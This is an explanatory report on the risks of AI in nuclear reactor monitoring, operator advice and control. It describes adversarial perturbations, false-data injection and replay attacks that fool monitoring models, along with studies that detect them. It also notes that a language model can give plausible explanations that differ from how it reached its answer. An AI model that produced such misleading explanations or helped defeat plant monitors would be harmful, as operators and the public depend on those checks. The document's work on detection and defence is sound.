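A model that tolerates random noise can still be misled by small, deliberate changes to its inputs. For example, if a model adds up 1,000 readings, each with a random error of about 0.01, most of the errors cancel out and the total changes by roughly 0.3. But if someone shifts every reading by 0.01 in the same direction, the total changes by 10. Real models are more complicated, but they can also be sensitive to many tiny, coordinated changes.

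Altered sensor data can mislead AI models that diagnose faults in the kind of machinery that plants monitor. Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, found that small changes to vibration signals greatly reduced the accuracy of six neural networks. They proposed a defence that rescales the data before it reaches the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021) tested seven other types of model that assess the health of bearings. All had F1 scores above 0.95 on the original data, but the lowest score on the altered data was 0.52. In a plant, such errors would lead to unnecessary repairs or leave a worn bearing in service.

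These tests are several years old and used machine parts, not reactors. An attack on a reactor would also be harder because changes to one signal have to fit the physics that connects it to others. A second model of a different type, or a simple calculation from physical laws, may therefore expose the change. Developers can also train the model on altered examples, though this mainly protects against the kinds of alteration they thought of.

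### False data and replay

An attacker who can change the data a model receives may not need to exploit the model itself. In false-data injection, the attacker replaces or alters sensor readings so that a system acts on a false plant state that the attacker chose, even if the model works perfectly.

Firewalls are meant to keep intruders away from the signals, as are data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Dahm and colleagues argue for also checking the physical process, in case those defences fail. For example, if a neutron count drops sharply but no control rod has moved, something is wrong with the data or with the plant. Comparing the count with a reading from a sensor connected to the control room by a separate route could show which.

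False data generated by a deep-learning model may also contain less noise than real measurements. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses this difference to detect attacks on electricity grids. Its test checks for residuals (the differences between measured and estimated values) that are unusually small as well as unusually large. With ordinary random noise, the test detected at least 97.7% of attacks and gave false alarms about 5% of the time. With less regular noise, it detected between 70% and 88%. A 5% false-alarm rate would be high for a control room, but treating an unusually close match as a warning could be useful there too.

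A replay attack replaces current readings with old, normal readings from the plant itself. The values are within their usual ranges and have the right amount of noise. If the attacker recorded several signals together, the signals are also consistent with one another, because they described the same real state. Dahm and colleagues cite a 2009 mathematical result by Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli showing that, in the long run, a common type of statistical detector may raise alarms during a replay no more often than on a normal day.

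A recording cannot respond to changes in the plant. If an operator inserts a control rod, the neutron count should fall, but replayed readings from steady running will stay where they were, however realistic they look. A monitoring model that takes the rod movement into account will predict a fall, so the residual between its prediction and the replayed reading will grow.

This method works only when conditions in the plant change. While a plant runs steadily, a recording of the same steady state may match the true readings almost exactly. Engineers can deal with this by adding small random variations to the control signals and checking that the readings show the corresponding response, a technique called watermarking. An old recording will contain the wrong variations. Watermarking makes control of the plant slightly less precise all the time, which may be hard to justify for a reactor that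 has never been attacked.

Stuxnet is the best-known case of replay at a nuclear facility. The malware, discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran while sending recorded normal data to the monitoring system, so the plant seemed to operators to be working properly. The attack did not involve a reactor or AI, but an AI monitor that depended on the same data would have received the same recording.

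### Two tests on reactor signals

Both 2025 Purdue studies used real signals from PUR-1 to test whether AI could detect false data. They assumed that an intruder already had access to the reactor's network, so their results are about detection, not the likelihood of an attack.

| | Dahm and colleagues | Vasili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False picture | The reactor has shut down, but it is really at power | The reactor is at power, but it is really shutting down |
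| Source of normal data | About 55 hours of operation | 47 runs of about an hour and a half, and 24 emergency shutdowns |
| Signals falsified | 1, 2 or 5 out of 8 | 1 to 6 out of 9 |
| Prediction | Neutron count five seconds ahead | Reconstruction of all nine signals |
| Accuracy on falsified data | 93% of seconds classified correctly | At least 96% of seconds classified correctly |
| False alarms on normal data | Under 1% of seconds | About 3% of seconds |

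Dahm and colleagues studied what they call false-data injection. The false data came from recordings of real shutdowns, so it was also a form of replay. Their model forecast the neutron count from all eight signals. The software averaged the residual over the last five seconds to catch sudden changes, and over the last minute to catch smaller ones that persisted.

The software detected only about 80% of the falsified seconds, but most of the misses came at the start, when the false readings still showed a reactor at steady power and were close to the truth. Once the false power began to fall, the software detected every attack. On normal data, it gave false alarms for 0.8% of seconds, which is still about 45 seconds in a typical run of an hour and a half. These seconds probably came in groups, so the number of separate alarms would be smaller.

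Vasili and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the signals into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild them. It makes larger errors when the combination of signals is unfamiliar. When the error was large, a second method, SHAP, estimated how much each signal contributed to it by replacing that signal with its expected behaviour and observing how the error changed. This correctly identified which signals were false, and flagged each one for at least 95% of the time it was false. The pattern became clear after about ten seconds of data.

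Identifying which signals are false would be very useful to operators, since a general warning that something is wrong leaves them unsure which instruments to trust. But the method depends on knowing what the signals should look like, and the researchers tested it only on emergency shutdowns, for which they had a clear expected pattern. They also used all 24 recorded shutdowns to train or validate the model, so the falsified tests may have included a shutdown already used to develop it.

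Accuracy also depended on the threshold. The researchers could see the results on falsified data when they chose the threshold that gave at least 96% accuracy in every test, but a plant would have to choose its threshold from normal data alone. With a slightly higher threshold, accuracy fell to 88% when only one signal was false but stayed around 97% when several were.

Neither study falsified the three signals that record whether each control rod is moving in, moving out or standing still, so true data was always available to contradict the false data. In the test by Dahm and colleagues with five false signals, a rod's recorded movement did not match its position in 94% of the seconds that the software flagged. The results do not show how well either method would work without such a contradiction. Dahm and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the AI system, which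 may be optimistic for software that many plants buy from the same supplier.

A power reactor would be a harder test in some ways because it has many more normal states. But it also has many more instruments, and an attacker would have to keep all their readings consistent. The Purdue results are encouraging for the cases they cover, but they don't show which difference matters more.

The two methods also detect errors more reliably than they identify causes. Dahm and colleagues check signals against simple rules about how they relate to one another, and treat two consecutive violations as proof of false data rather than a broken instrument. That inference is too strong, because a faulty neutron counter or a loose cable could break the same rules for much longer than two seconds. They left slow drift and readings scaled up or down to future work, so the tests did not cover the kind of sensor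 error that plants deal with most routinely.

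## How can AI mislead the people in the control room?

The warnings in the Purdue tests would help only if operators understood them and responded well. An operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out the cause, choose a response and carry it out. AI could support each stage, as Bye notes, but it could also mislead the operator at each one. The standard example of operators misreading a reactor without AI is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

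### Three Mile Island

Soon after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's Unit 2 stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, and the reactor at first responded normally. Its coolant grew hotter and expanded, which raised the pressure, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened to let steam out. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core.

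The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. A light on the control panel led the crew to think the valve had closed. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) explains that the light showed only that the valve's controls had sent a signal to close it.

The crew also drew the wrong conclusion from a reading that was probably correct. Pressure in the cooling system fell while the water level in the pressuriser rose. Operators had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because that makes the pressure hard to control. They took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. Two emergency cooling pumps had started automatically two minutes into the event. About two and a half minutes later, an operator turned one off and slowed the other,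 which cut the flow of emergency water by more than 90%.

A minute after that, water in the cooling system began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor into the pressuriser and raised the level there, so the water-level reading became more reassuring as the reactor lost water. No instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, one seemed unnecessary because the vessel was always full in normal operation.

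Several other instruments pointed to a leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached about 140 °C, and one emergency procedure listed 93 °C as a sign of an open valve. The crew discounted the reading because a small leak had kept the pipe close to 93 °C for some time. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water in the sump, the pit that collects leaks at the bottom of the containment building. But about 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Craig Faust, one of the operators, later told investigators.

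The crew closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., more than two hours after the relief valve stuck. By then, water no longer covered the top of the core, and part of the core melted. The NRC reports that the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable health effects.

The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. But it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause, because the equipment, procedures and training had all added to the crew's confusion. In September 1977, a relief valve had already stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also interrupted the emergency cooling as the pressuriser level rose. That event did not damage the core, according to the news outlet BTW Media.

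An AI assistant could have helped at Three Mile Island or made things worse. A model that checked pressure and level together might have flagged the unusual combination within minutes, and a search of past events might have found the similar one at Davis-Besse. But a model trained on the plant's own records would have learned, as the crew had, that a hot drain pipe was normal. A language model that took the valve light as proof that the valve was closed would have ruled out the correct diagnosis, which was that the valve was stuck open.

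### From alarm to action

An alarm filter would have been welcome in that control room, but the crew could still have missed the leak if the filter had ranked the sump alarm too low. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) calls this an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the automated system did not prompt them, even though the lack of a prompt may only reflect gaps in its training data. Unlike 100 unsorted alarms, a short, tidy list does not make operators aware that they may have missed something.

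During diagnosis, the main danger is a fluent but wrong explanation. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested Gemma 4, an open model that fits on a single workstation, on 14 past NRC multiple-choice exams in reactor fundamentals. The model initially answered 52% of the 697 questions correctly and passed none of the exams, which have a pass mark of 80%. After the researchers trained it on other exam questions with worked explanations and gave it access to reference handbooks, it passed eight, but it still got about one answer in five wrong.

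Larger commercial models would probably do better, but many plants cannot send their data to an outside company. The exam also tests only part of what an adviser would have to do. It has no questions on emergency procedures, and human candidates must also pass a written exam on their own plant and an operating test. A model could pass the fundamentals exam and still be poor at diagnosing an accident from live readings.

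A wrong diagnosis does further damage if it stops people from looking for other explanations, which Stein calls hypothesis narrowing. For example, an assistant might wrongly suggest a faulty level sensor as the likely cause. An operator could easily discover the error, but only by continuing to investigate.

An error in diagnosis can then lead to the wrong plan. Suppose pressure is falling because a tube in a steam generator has broken and coolant is escaping into the steam system. An assistant that mistakes this for a leak inside the containment building could display the steps for that leak and omit the step of isolating the damaged steam generator. After Three Mile Island, plants rewrote their emergency procedures to start from symptoms such as pressure and temperature, so that crews can keep the core cool before they know exactly what has gone wrong. An assistant that skipped ahead to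 diagnosing the cause would weaken this protection.

When procedures do not cover a situation, control room crews can make biased decisions even without AI. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen et al., 2018) found evidence of this among five crews of licensed operators in a realistic simulation. An AI system could counter these biases by suggesting a possibility the crew had not considered, or reinforce them by agreeing with the crew's first guess.

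Automating control actions can also hide faults from operators. For example, a controller might make up for a slow leak by adding water. The water level stays normal, so nobody notices the leak until the controller reaches its limit and hands control back. The operator then has to take over a plant in an unusual state after hours of watching a steady display.

In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected after ice affected the airspeed sensors, and the crew did not make the manual recovery the situation required. Stein sees the crash as an example of how skills shaped by automation can fail when the automation does, though he cautions against blaming it on automation bias alone. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* predicts that operators of new reactors may perform few manual actions in routine operation and will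 rely entirely on displays to recognise abnormal conditions.

### When automation acts on a false reading

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose more likely to rise too steeply during take-off. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep. MCAS was conventional software without machine learning. On two flights, false readings from faulty sensors caused MCAS to push the nose down when it should not have. The crashes killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*).

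The pilots could not see what MCAS was doing or why, and their operations manual did not mention it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) uses the case as a warning to the nuclear industry. The pilots' confusion began before MCAS activated, so the hidden software was only part of the problem.

At Three Mile Island, the automatic system correctly started the emergency cooling, but the operators overrode it because they had a false picture of the plant. On the 737 MAX, the automatic system acted on a faulty sensor reading, and the pilots tried to resist it. A rule that always favoured either the human or the machine would therefore have failed in one of these cases. Both crews needed better information about their equipment. At Three Mile Island that was the valve's real position, and on the 737 MAX it was the sensor fault and the software's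 response to it.

Engineers call this kind of visibility transparency, but Skraaning and colleagues point out that engineers use the word in two opposite senses. "Seeing-into" transparency lets operators observe the automation's goals, workings and effects. "Seeing-through" transparency means the automation is so unobtrusive that people feel they are working directly on the task. Stability control in cars is a successful example of the second kind, since drivers do not need to follow each correction. Boeing took the same approach with MCAS, but a single faulty sensor could activate it.

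Bye uses "seeing-through" differently, to mean explaining the automation's purpose and the reasons for its conclusions. He does not expect operators to understand how AI works internally, but he thinks such explanations might be achievable. That is a sensible aim, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer. A list of the readings it received and the actions it has taken would be easier to verify.

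### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission and also to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Most measurements of this bias come from medicine and aviation.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which presumably means participants worried more about the patients who were safe than about those in danger.

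Stein cites a study of clinicians in 13 US states that found a similar imbalance. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. In other medical experiments he reviews, clinicians who consulted an automated aid changed a correct answer to a wrong one 6% to 11% of the time. Experts were less vulnerable than novices but not immune. In aviation simulator research, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, even though they had said they would not.

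These figures may not apply to reactor operators. Many of the nursing students had little clinical experience, whereas reactor operators train for years on one plant and work in crews with written procedures. But working in a crew may help less than expected. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag.

People can also trust a system more or less than its reliability warrants, a problem called miscalibrated trust. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in real-world automation, discusses experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants turned to an automatic system during faults they could not manage by hand, even though the system was not very reliable. Reactor operators might likewise rely on an AI adviser most when they are overloaded and have the least time to check it.

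Miscalibrated trust can cancel out an improvement in the AI. Suppose an adviser is wrong in one case out of 100 and operators catch 90% of its errors, so one case in 1,000 goes wrong. If the supplier halves the error rate, but operators grow more trusting and catch only 70% of errors, 1.5 cases in 1,000 go wrong. A test of the model alone would not reveal this increase.

### Experiments with reactor operators

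There is very little public evidence on how licensed reactor operators respond to wrong AI advice. The NRC acknowledges that much of its human-factors guidance rests on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence, and that only a limited amount rests on experiments in a nuclear setting.

The most relevant experiment used conventional automation. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) studied expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews tested a plant's pressure relief system with a computerised procedure system, working either manually or at one of three levels of automation. Sometimes a valve failed to close. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure, and it improved their sense of which measurements mattered.

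The researchers took this as evidence against the "lumberjack effect", the idea that more automation improves routine work but makes failures worse, just as taller trees fall harder. A review of 18 earlier studies had supported the effect, but the review lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues disputed the conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They were defending their own theory, but their main objection is a good one. The valve failed, while the procedure system that advised the crews kept working. The experiment therefore tested whether a reliable aid helps people handle a plant failure, and it provides little evidence about what happens when the aid is wrong. Operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt less involved as automation increased.

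There were also only eight crews in each condition. If a wrong adviser misled one crew in ten, there would be a 43% chance that none of eight crews would be misled (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), so a null result could easily miss a problem that matters for safety.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes an experiment with a better design, conducted outside the nuclear industry. Participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that gave perfect advice several times. The aid then disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another, while a control group never had it. Repeating the experiment with licensed reactor crews would show how much harm comes from losing an aid they rely on and how much comes from following wrong advice.

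### The case for AI advice

Crews also make mistakes without AI, so a crew with an AI adviser should be compared with the same crew without one. Some of the medical results show large benefits. In a chest-pain triage experiment that Stein describes, help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, raised accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another.

Evidence from nuclear settings is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Graduate students acting as reactor operators made decisions faster, made fewer errors, and reported a lower mental workload when a decision-support system helped them choose a procedure. Licensed operators might gain less, because they already know the procedures well.

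*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connected the language model GPT-4o to live data from a test loop that imitates a small reactor. The model correctly judged that an 11 °C temperature rise in the main loop and heater temperatures of 90 °C were acceptable. It also recommended changing the controls in 5% steps with 30-second pauses and named the measurements to watch. These answers were sensible, but good advice is much harder to give after a sensor has failed than when conditions are acceptable.

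AI advice is most promising when it points operators to something they can check for themselves. At Three Mile Island, it would have been enough to point out that the pressure was falling while the pressuriser level rose, and that the drain pipe was much hotter than usual. The crew could have confirmed both in seconds. A monitoring model can make such comparisons continuously, without getting tired or distracted by other alarms. A false alarm takes up some of the crew's time but doesn't necessarily lead them to take a wrong action. A single confident diagnosis helps more when it is right, but it is harder to check and more dangerous when it is wrong.

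### Do the proposed remedies work?

Explaining the AI's advice has done little to help people spot its mistakes. In the 13-state study, clinicians with biased AI were 9.1 points below their normal accuracy when it came with explanations and 11.3 points below without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Ohio State University experiment, some participants saw notes on the relevant patient data alongside the prediction. The notes had very little influence, even when they did not support the prediction.

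Showing operators what the equipment is doing has a better record. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in nuclear simulators. Crews benefited from more visible automation when it controlled individual components, but not when it carried out steps of a procedure. Outside the nuclear field, *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that people used automation more accurately when they could see more of what it was doing. Letting them choose how much to see added no further benefit. In a 2009 experiment at the Halden project's simulator, however, extra information about the automation overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks.

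An AI system could also show a confidence level with each prediction. Predictions marked 90% should be right nine times out of ten. But these figures are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and people may give them too little attention. The AI in the Ohio State experiment gave its predictions as percentages, and participants still followed them when they were badly wrong. A separate warning that the readings fall outside the training data would be more useful.

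Independent verification addresses the problem more directly. One operator could diagnose the fault from the ordinary instruments before seeing the AI's answer, and a colleague could then compare the two diagnoses. A second person who only reads the AI's output adds much less. Independent diagnosis takes time, but crews would often have some because the protection system handles the fastest events automatically.

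In 2003, during the Iraq war, operators of the US Patriot missile system fired on two friendly aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. The operators had the authority to question the classification, but verification was mostly a formality because their training had not put enough emphasis on it. Stein also cites experiments in which people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable, whereas having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect.

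An outsider may notice what a crew has stopped questioning. Shortly after 6 a.m. during the accident at Three Mile Island, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked by telephone whether the backup valve was shut. The crew shut it at about that time, though accounts differ on whether his question prompted them. A remote expert who saw the same AI summary as the crew would be less likely to ask such a question.

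Regular manual practice is the best available remedy for loss of skill. Aviation research suggests that training works better when the automation fails during an exercise than when instructors only warn that it might, although some automation bias remains. Reactor operators already train in simulators, so instructors could have an AI adviser give a wrong diagnosis without warning the crew. They could measure how often crews notice the error and require more practice if that rate falls.

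Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could keep operators alert by randomly giving them good and bad advice. This makes sense in a simulator, but in a running plant the bad advice could mislead a tired operator, and a crew used to ignoring the model's advice might also ignore a correct warning.

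## Could a wrong AI output lead to a severe accident?

A wrong AI output does not damage reactor fuel by itself. The fuel overheats only if it makes far more heat than the water can remove, or goes without cooling for too long, and neither the plant's protection systems nor its staff correct the problem in time. An AI error that only disrupts normal operation usually ends in an automatic shutdown. The serious errors are those that also weaken the shutdown, the cooling or the operators' ability to recover.

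A power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear weapon. Most power reactors use uranium that contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, the easily split form, while weapons use about 90%. A weapon also has to force its material together in a tiny fraction of a second, and a reactor has no mechanism for that. Steam caused the explosion that destroyed the reactor at Chernobyl in 1986, and hydrogen from overheated fuel caused the explosions at Fukushima in 2011. The danger to the public comes from radioactive material that leaves the damaged fuel and escapes the containment building. At Three Mile Island, the building kept most of that material in.

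### Maintenance and advice

In 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which groups AI systems by how seriously a failure could affect safety and how much the system does without people. If an AI tool helps staff maintain safety equipment, the regulators want a robust check of its output, because an unnoticed error could have serious consequences.

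Maintenance of less critical equipment can matter too. The regulators imagine an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, each stop shuts down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than it should. Such shutdowns normally end safely. In June 2007, the turbine at Browns Ferry Unit 1 in Alabama stopped because too much water had collected in a drain tank. According to NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 18, 2007* (2007), all the control rods went in and the plant did not need its emergency cooling.

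A hidden fault in standby equipment is worse than a turbine that stops too often. Suppose, for illustration, that a standby cooling pump develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average, and that staff discover it only when they test the pump. With monthly tests, a fault lasts about half a month, so the pump is out of order roughly one time in 240. If the plant follows an AI tool's advice and tests the pump once a year, that becomes one time in 20. With two such pumps that fail independently, the chance that both are out of order rises from about one in 58,000 to one in 400. (In practice, a plant's licence restricts changes to many test intervals.)

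Analysts already include faults left behind by maintenance, which they call "type A failures", in their risk calculations. Bye reports that many analysts are debating whether such failures will become more important. One reason is that engineers may use AI to design plants on assumptions that turn out to be wrong, and operators would then have to deal with the result.

AI advice can affect the plant only through its operators, but they can override automatic systems. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut back emergency cooling that had started correctly. Wrong advice could lead to fuel damage in a similar way if a crew followed it, stopped the cooling or failed to restore it, and did not notice the mistake in time. In many accidents, they would have an hour or more to notice. Shutting down a healthy reactor on wrong advice would be expensive but would do little harm.

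The crew is often the last safeguard against bad advice, but Stein argues that experts do less of their own checking when they use an AI system, even a highly accurate one.

### Control and protection

An AI controller acts on the plant directly, but its mistakes usually show up in measurements that the protection system watches. Suppose a controller wrongly pulls control rods out of the core. As power rises, the coolant temperatures reach a limit and the protection system drops the rods. Fuel damage would require the rods not to drop, or the cooling to fail afterwards. Some disturbances do not even get as far as a shutdown, because automatic power reductions restore the balance first, as Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* explains. ("Scram" is the industry's word for a rapid shutdown.)

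A false reading can also cause a shutdown when the core is healthy. In August 2007, a sensing line came loose at Browns Ferry Unit 1 and made the flow of water through the core look too low. The reactor was at full power and shut down automatically, according to the NRC event report. NRC inspectors later blamed the shutdown on slow repair of a leaking fitting on the flow instrument. If the same fault had made the flow look too high, the reactor would have kept running with a false flow reading.

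Handing control from a machine to a person brings further risks. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One in which staff did not finish switching the control rods from automatic to manual, and power rose too high within about 40 seconds. The researchers consider inadequate handover a major hazard of automation. An AI controller might, for example, ask for help too late.

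An AI controller that ran several parts of a plant could also cause more complicated disturbances than a single broken valve would. For example, it might raise the reactor's power and cut the cooling water supply at the same time. The protection system would still detect the rising temperature, but the engineers who chose its limits may have assumed that only one of these would happen at a time. US rules require safety systems to work despite "credible failures" in other systems, but this covers only the failures that engineers consider credible.

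Protection is the most dangerous of the four uses of AI because the protection system normally catches the other systems' errors. An unnecessary shutdown costs the plant money, but if an AI protection system fails to shut down a reactor in trouble, only a separate backup system or an alert operator can do so. An AI system that only adjusts the shutdown limits has the same weakness if all the protection channels use those limits.

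Bye notes that AI engineers may talk about 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of about one in a million. The three regulators say that in some applications failure may have such severe consequences that AI would be very hard to justify. They recommend pairing AI with the simplest technology that can prevent its failures from causing harm.

### An event tree with invented numbers

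Risk analysts use event trees to combine steps like these. They start with a disturbance and multiply its frequency by the probability of each later failure needed for an accident. The figures in this example are illustrative, and the cases differ only in whether the AI controller and the protection system share data.

| Step | Independent protection | Some shared data |
|---|---|---|
| AI control causes a disturbance that needs a shutdown | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
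| Protection fails | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Operators fail to recover | Not counted | 1 in 10 |
| Core damage frequency | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |

If the AI controller causes a serious disturbance once every ten years, and an independent protection system fails once in 100,000 demands for reasons unrelated to the AI, the chance of both happening together is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million per year. This estimate is pessimistic because it leaves out the chance that the operators step in.

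With some shared data, 1% of the disturbances come from false readings that also defeat the protection system. Operators then prevent a severe accident nine times out of ten. The risk is therefore 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 per year. That is 100 times higher than without shared data, even though this estimate includes help from the operators.

One in 10,000 per reactor-year is also the NRC's goal for core damage frequency. That goal covers accidents from all causes, so the AI controller in this example would use up the whole allowance by itself. The relative increase would be larger at plants that do much better than the goal. Some Japanese utilities estimate core damage frequencies between one in a million and one in 100,000 per reactor-year, so the AI controller would add at least ten times their existing risk. According to EPRI, the NRC also has a goal of one in 100,000 per year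 for large early releases of radioactivity, and other countries use different criteria.

Exceeding the goal would not automatically make a plant illegal. In a policy paper, the NRC describes the goals as general guidance that is not meant for specific licensing decisions, although in 1996 its advisory committee on reactor safety wanted to make the core damage goal a fundamental one. NRC (1997) also acknowledged that its staff had not stated how confident they should be that a plant meets the goals. A small difference between an estimate and the goal therefore means little, but a hundredfold difference is hard to ignore.

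The controller is equally accurate in both columns of the table. A test of its accuracy alone could not tell them apart.

In this calculation, halving the controller's errors reduces the risk as much as halving the share of errors that defeat protection, but independence matters more because engineers can improve it much further. Lowering the second result to one in a million through accuracy alone would require a controller that causes one serious disturbance every 1,000 years instead of one every ten years, and it is doubtful that anyone could measure such a rate. Separate sensors and wiring for the protection system could remove most of the shared failures without any improvement in the AI. If the protection system were fully independent, even a controller that was ten times less accurate would contribute a risk of only one in 100,000 per year.

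The example leaves out some things that could make the result worse. If the operators see the same false data as the machines, they might fail half the time instead of one time in ten, which would raise the second result to five in 10,000. The tree also stops at the shutdown, but the fuel still needs cooling for days afterwards. A real assessment would have separate branches for the loss of pumps, water and electricity, and would cover whether the AI controller could affect any of them.

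### Shared sensors, shared models and past repairs

The most obvious link between control and protection is a shared sensor, like the temperature detectors in the Westinghouse design. AI could add another link through software that checks sensor readings and may replace a suspicious one with an estimate. This is useful on a display if the operator can tell which value is estimated. But if the protection system also received the estimates, whether it shut down the reactor would depend on the AI model, even if nobody had intended to use AI for protection. The protection system should therefore read its sensors directly. A monitoring tool can also link the two systems without sending a signal to either. If technicians don't calibrate a group of drifting sensors because the tool wrongly showed that they didn't need it, every system that uses those sensors will have the same error.

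The three regulators warn of common-cause failure when several reactor sites use the same AI system. A faulty update could, for example, lead 20 plants to postpone the same repair. The average risk per plant might look small, but the failures would happen together, so engineers could not learn from the first in time to prevent the others. If many large reactors shut down on the same day, the electricity grid could also become unstable, just when the reactors needed outside power for their cooling pumps. The reactors have diesel generators for this situation, but each would have lost one layer of defence. However, a shared model also allows a supplier that finds a fault at one plant to correct it at all of them.

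In 1983, poor maintenance caused a reactor protection system to fail, with no AI involved. On 22 February, Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey was starting up at 20% power when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a shutdown signal, but neither of the two trip breakers opened, so the control rods still had power and did not drop. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, investigators focused on why the operators had shut it down and missed that the breakers had failed.

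The plant restarted, and on 25 February both breakers failed again. This time the operators took about 30 seconds to shut the reactor down. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) explains that the manual switch worked because its signal also went to a separate coil that could open the breakers, whereas the automatic signal went only to a device that had stuck. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

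If a protection system failed at random once in 100,000 demands, the chance of two failures in a row would be one in ten billion. Salem had two failures within three days because they shared a cause that was still present after the first. The NRC later acknowledged substantial uncertainties in industry estimates of how often a reactor would fail to shut down. The figure in the event tree is also substantially uncertain.

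The owners paid a fine of $850,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, argues in *Fission Stories #106* that the same fault at full power could have caused a very serious accident. That is plausible because the fuel would have been producing far more heat. However, the operators would still have had a manual switch, which worked both times.

An NRC task force blamed poor maintenance and management, according to the NRC minutes, but proposed adding a second, different shutdown system to Westinghouse reactors. In the agency's advisory committee, W. Kerr asked, "How does this fix match the problem?" His question also applies to AI. A second shutdown system helps only if the same maintenance error cannot disable both systems. If one AI tool plans the maintenance of both, they are not fully independent, even though their designs differ.

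### Two faults in plant networks

Two incidents at American plants in the 2000s showed how digital links can spread a fault. Neither involved AI or damaged any fuel.

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, a self-spreading program, got into the computer network at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. It came in through a consultant's data line that bypassed the company's firewall, which would have blocked it. The worm flooded the network with traffic until computers could no longer communicate. NRC (2003) reports that the plant lost its safety display, which brings together the measurements operators most need in an emergency, for 4 hours 50 minutes, and its process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes. The losses made the operators' work harder, but the control and protection systems kept working.

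The incident had limited consequences partly because the reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a large hole in the lid of its pressure vessel. OODA Loop (2003) reports that the safety display also had an analogue backup, which the worm did not affect. An NRC (2003) press release says that neither of the lost systems affects safe operation. Losing them does not directly affect the reactor, but regulators introduced safety displays after Three Mile Island because operators had misread the plant, so losing one would matter more during an accident than during a long shutdown.

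The staff at Davis-Besse at least knew they had lost the display. If an AI assistant keeps producing normal-looking summaries from old data, operators may not notice anything is wrong. Showing the time of the latest measurement beside each summary would be a simple precaution.

The cause at Davis-Besse was partly organisational. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but the engineers responsible for the plant computers did not know about it. The company's IT staff had handled an NRC order about outside connections without telling them. An AI tool that needs a supplier's remote updates could open a similar route unless plant engineers know about every connection. Bye notes that nuclear plants do not directly link their administrative and operating systems, but that a weak link may still exist.

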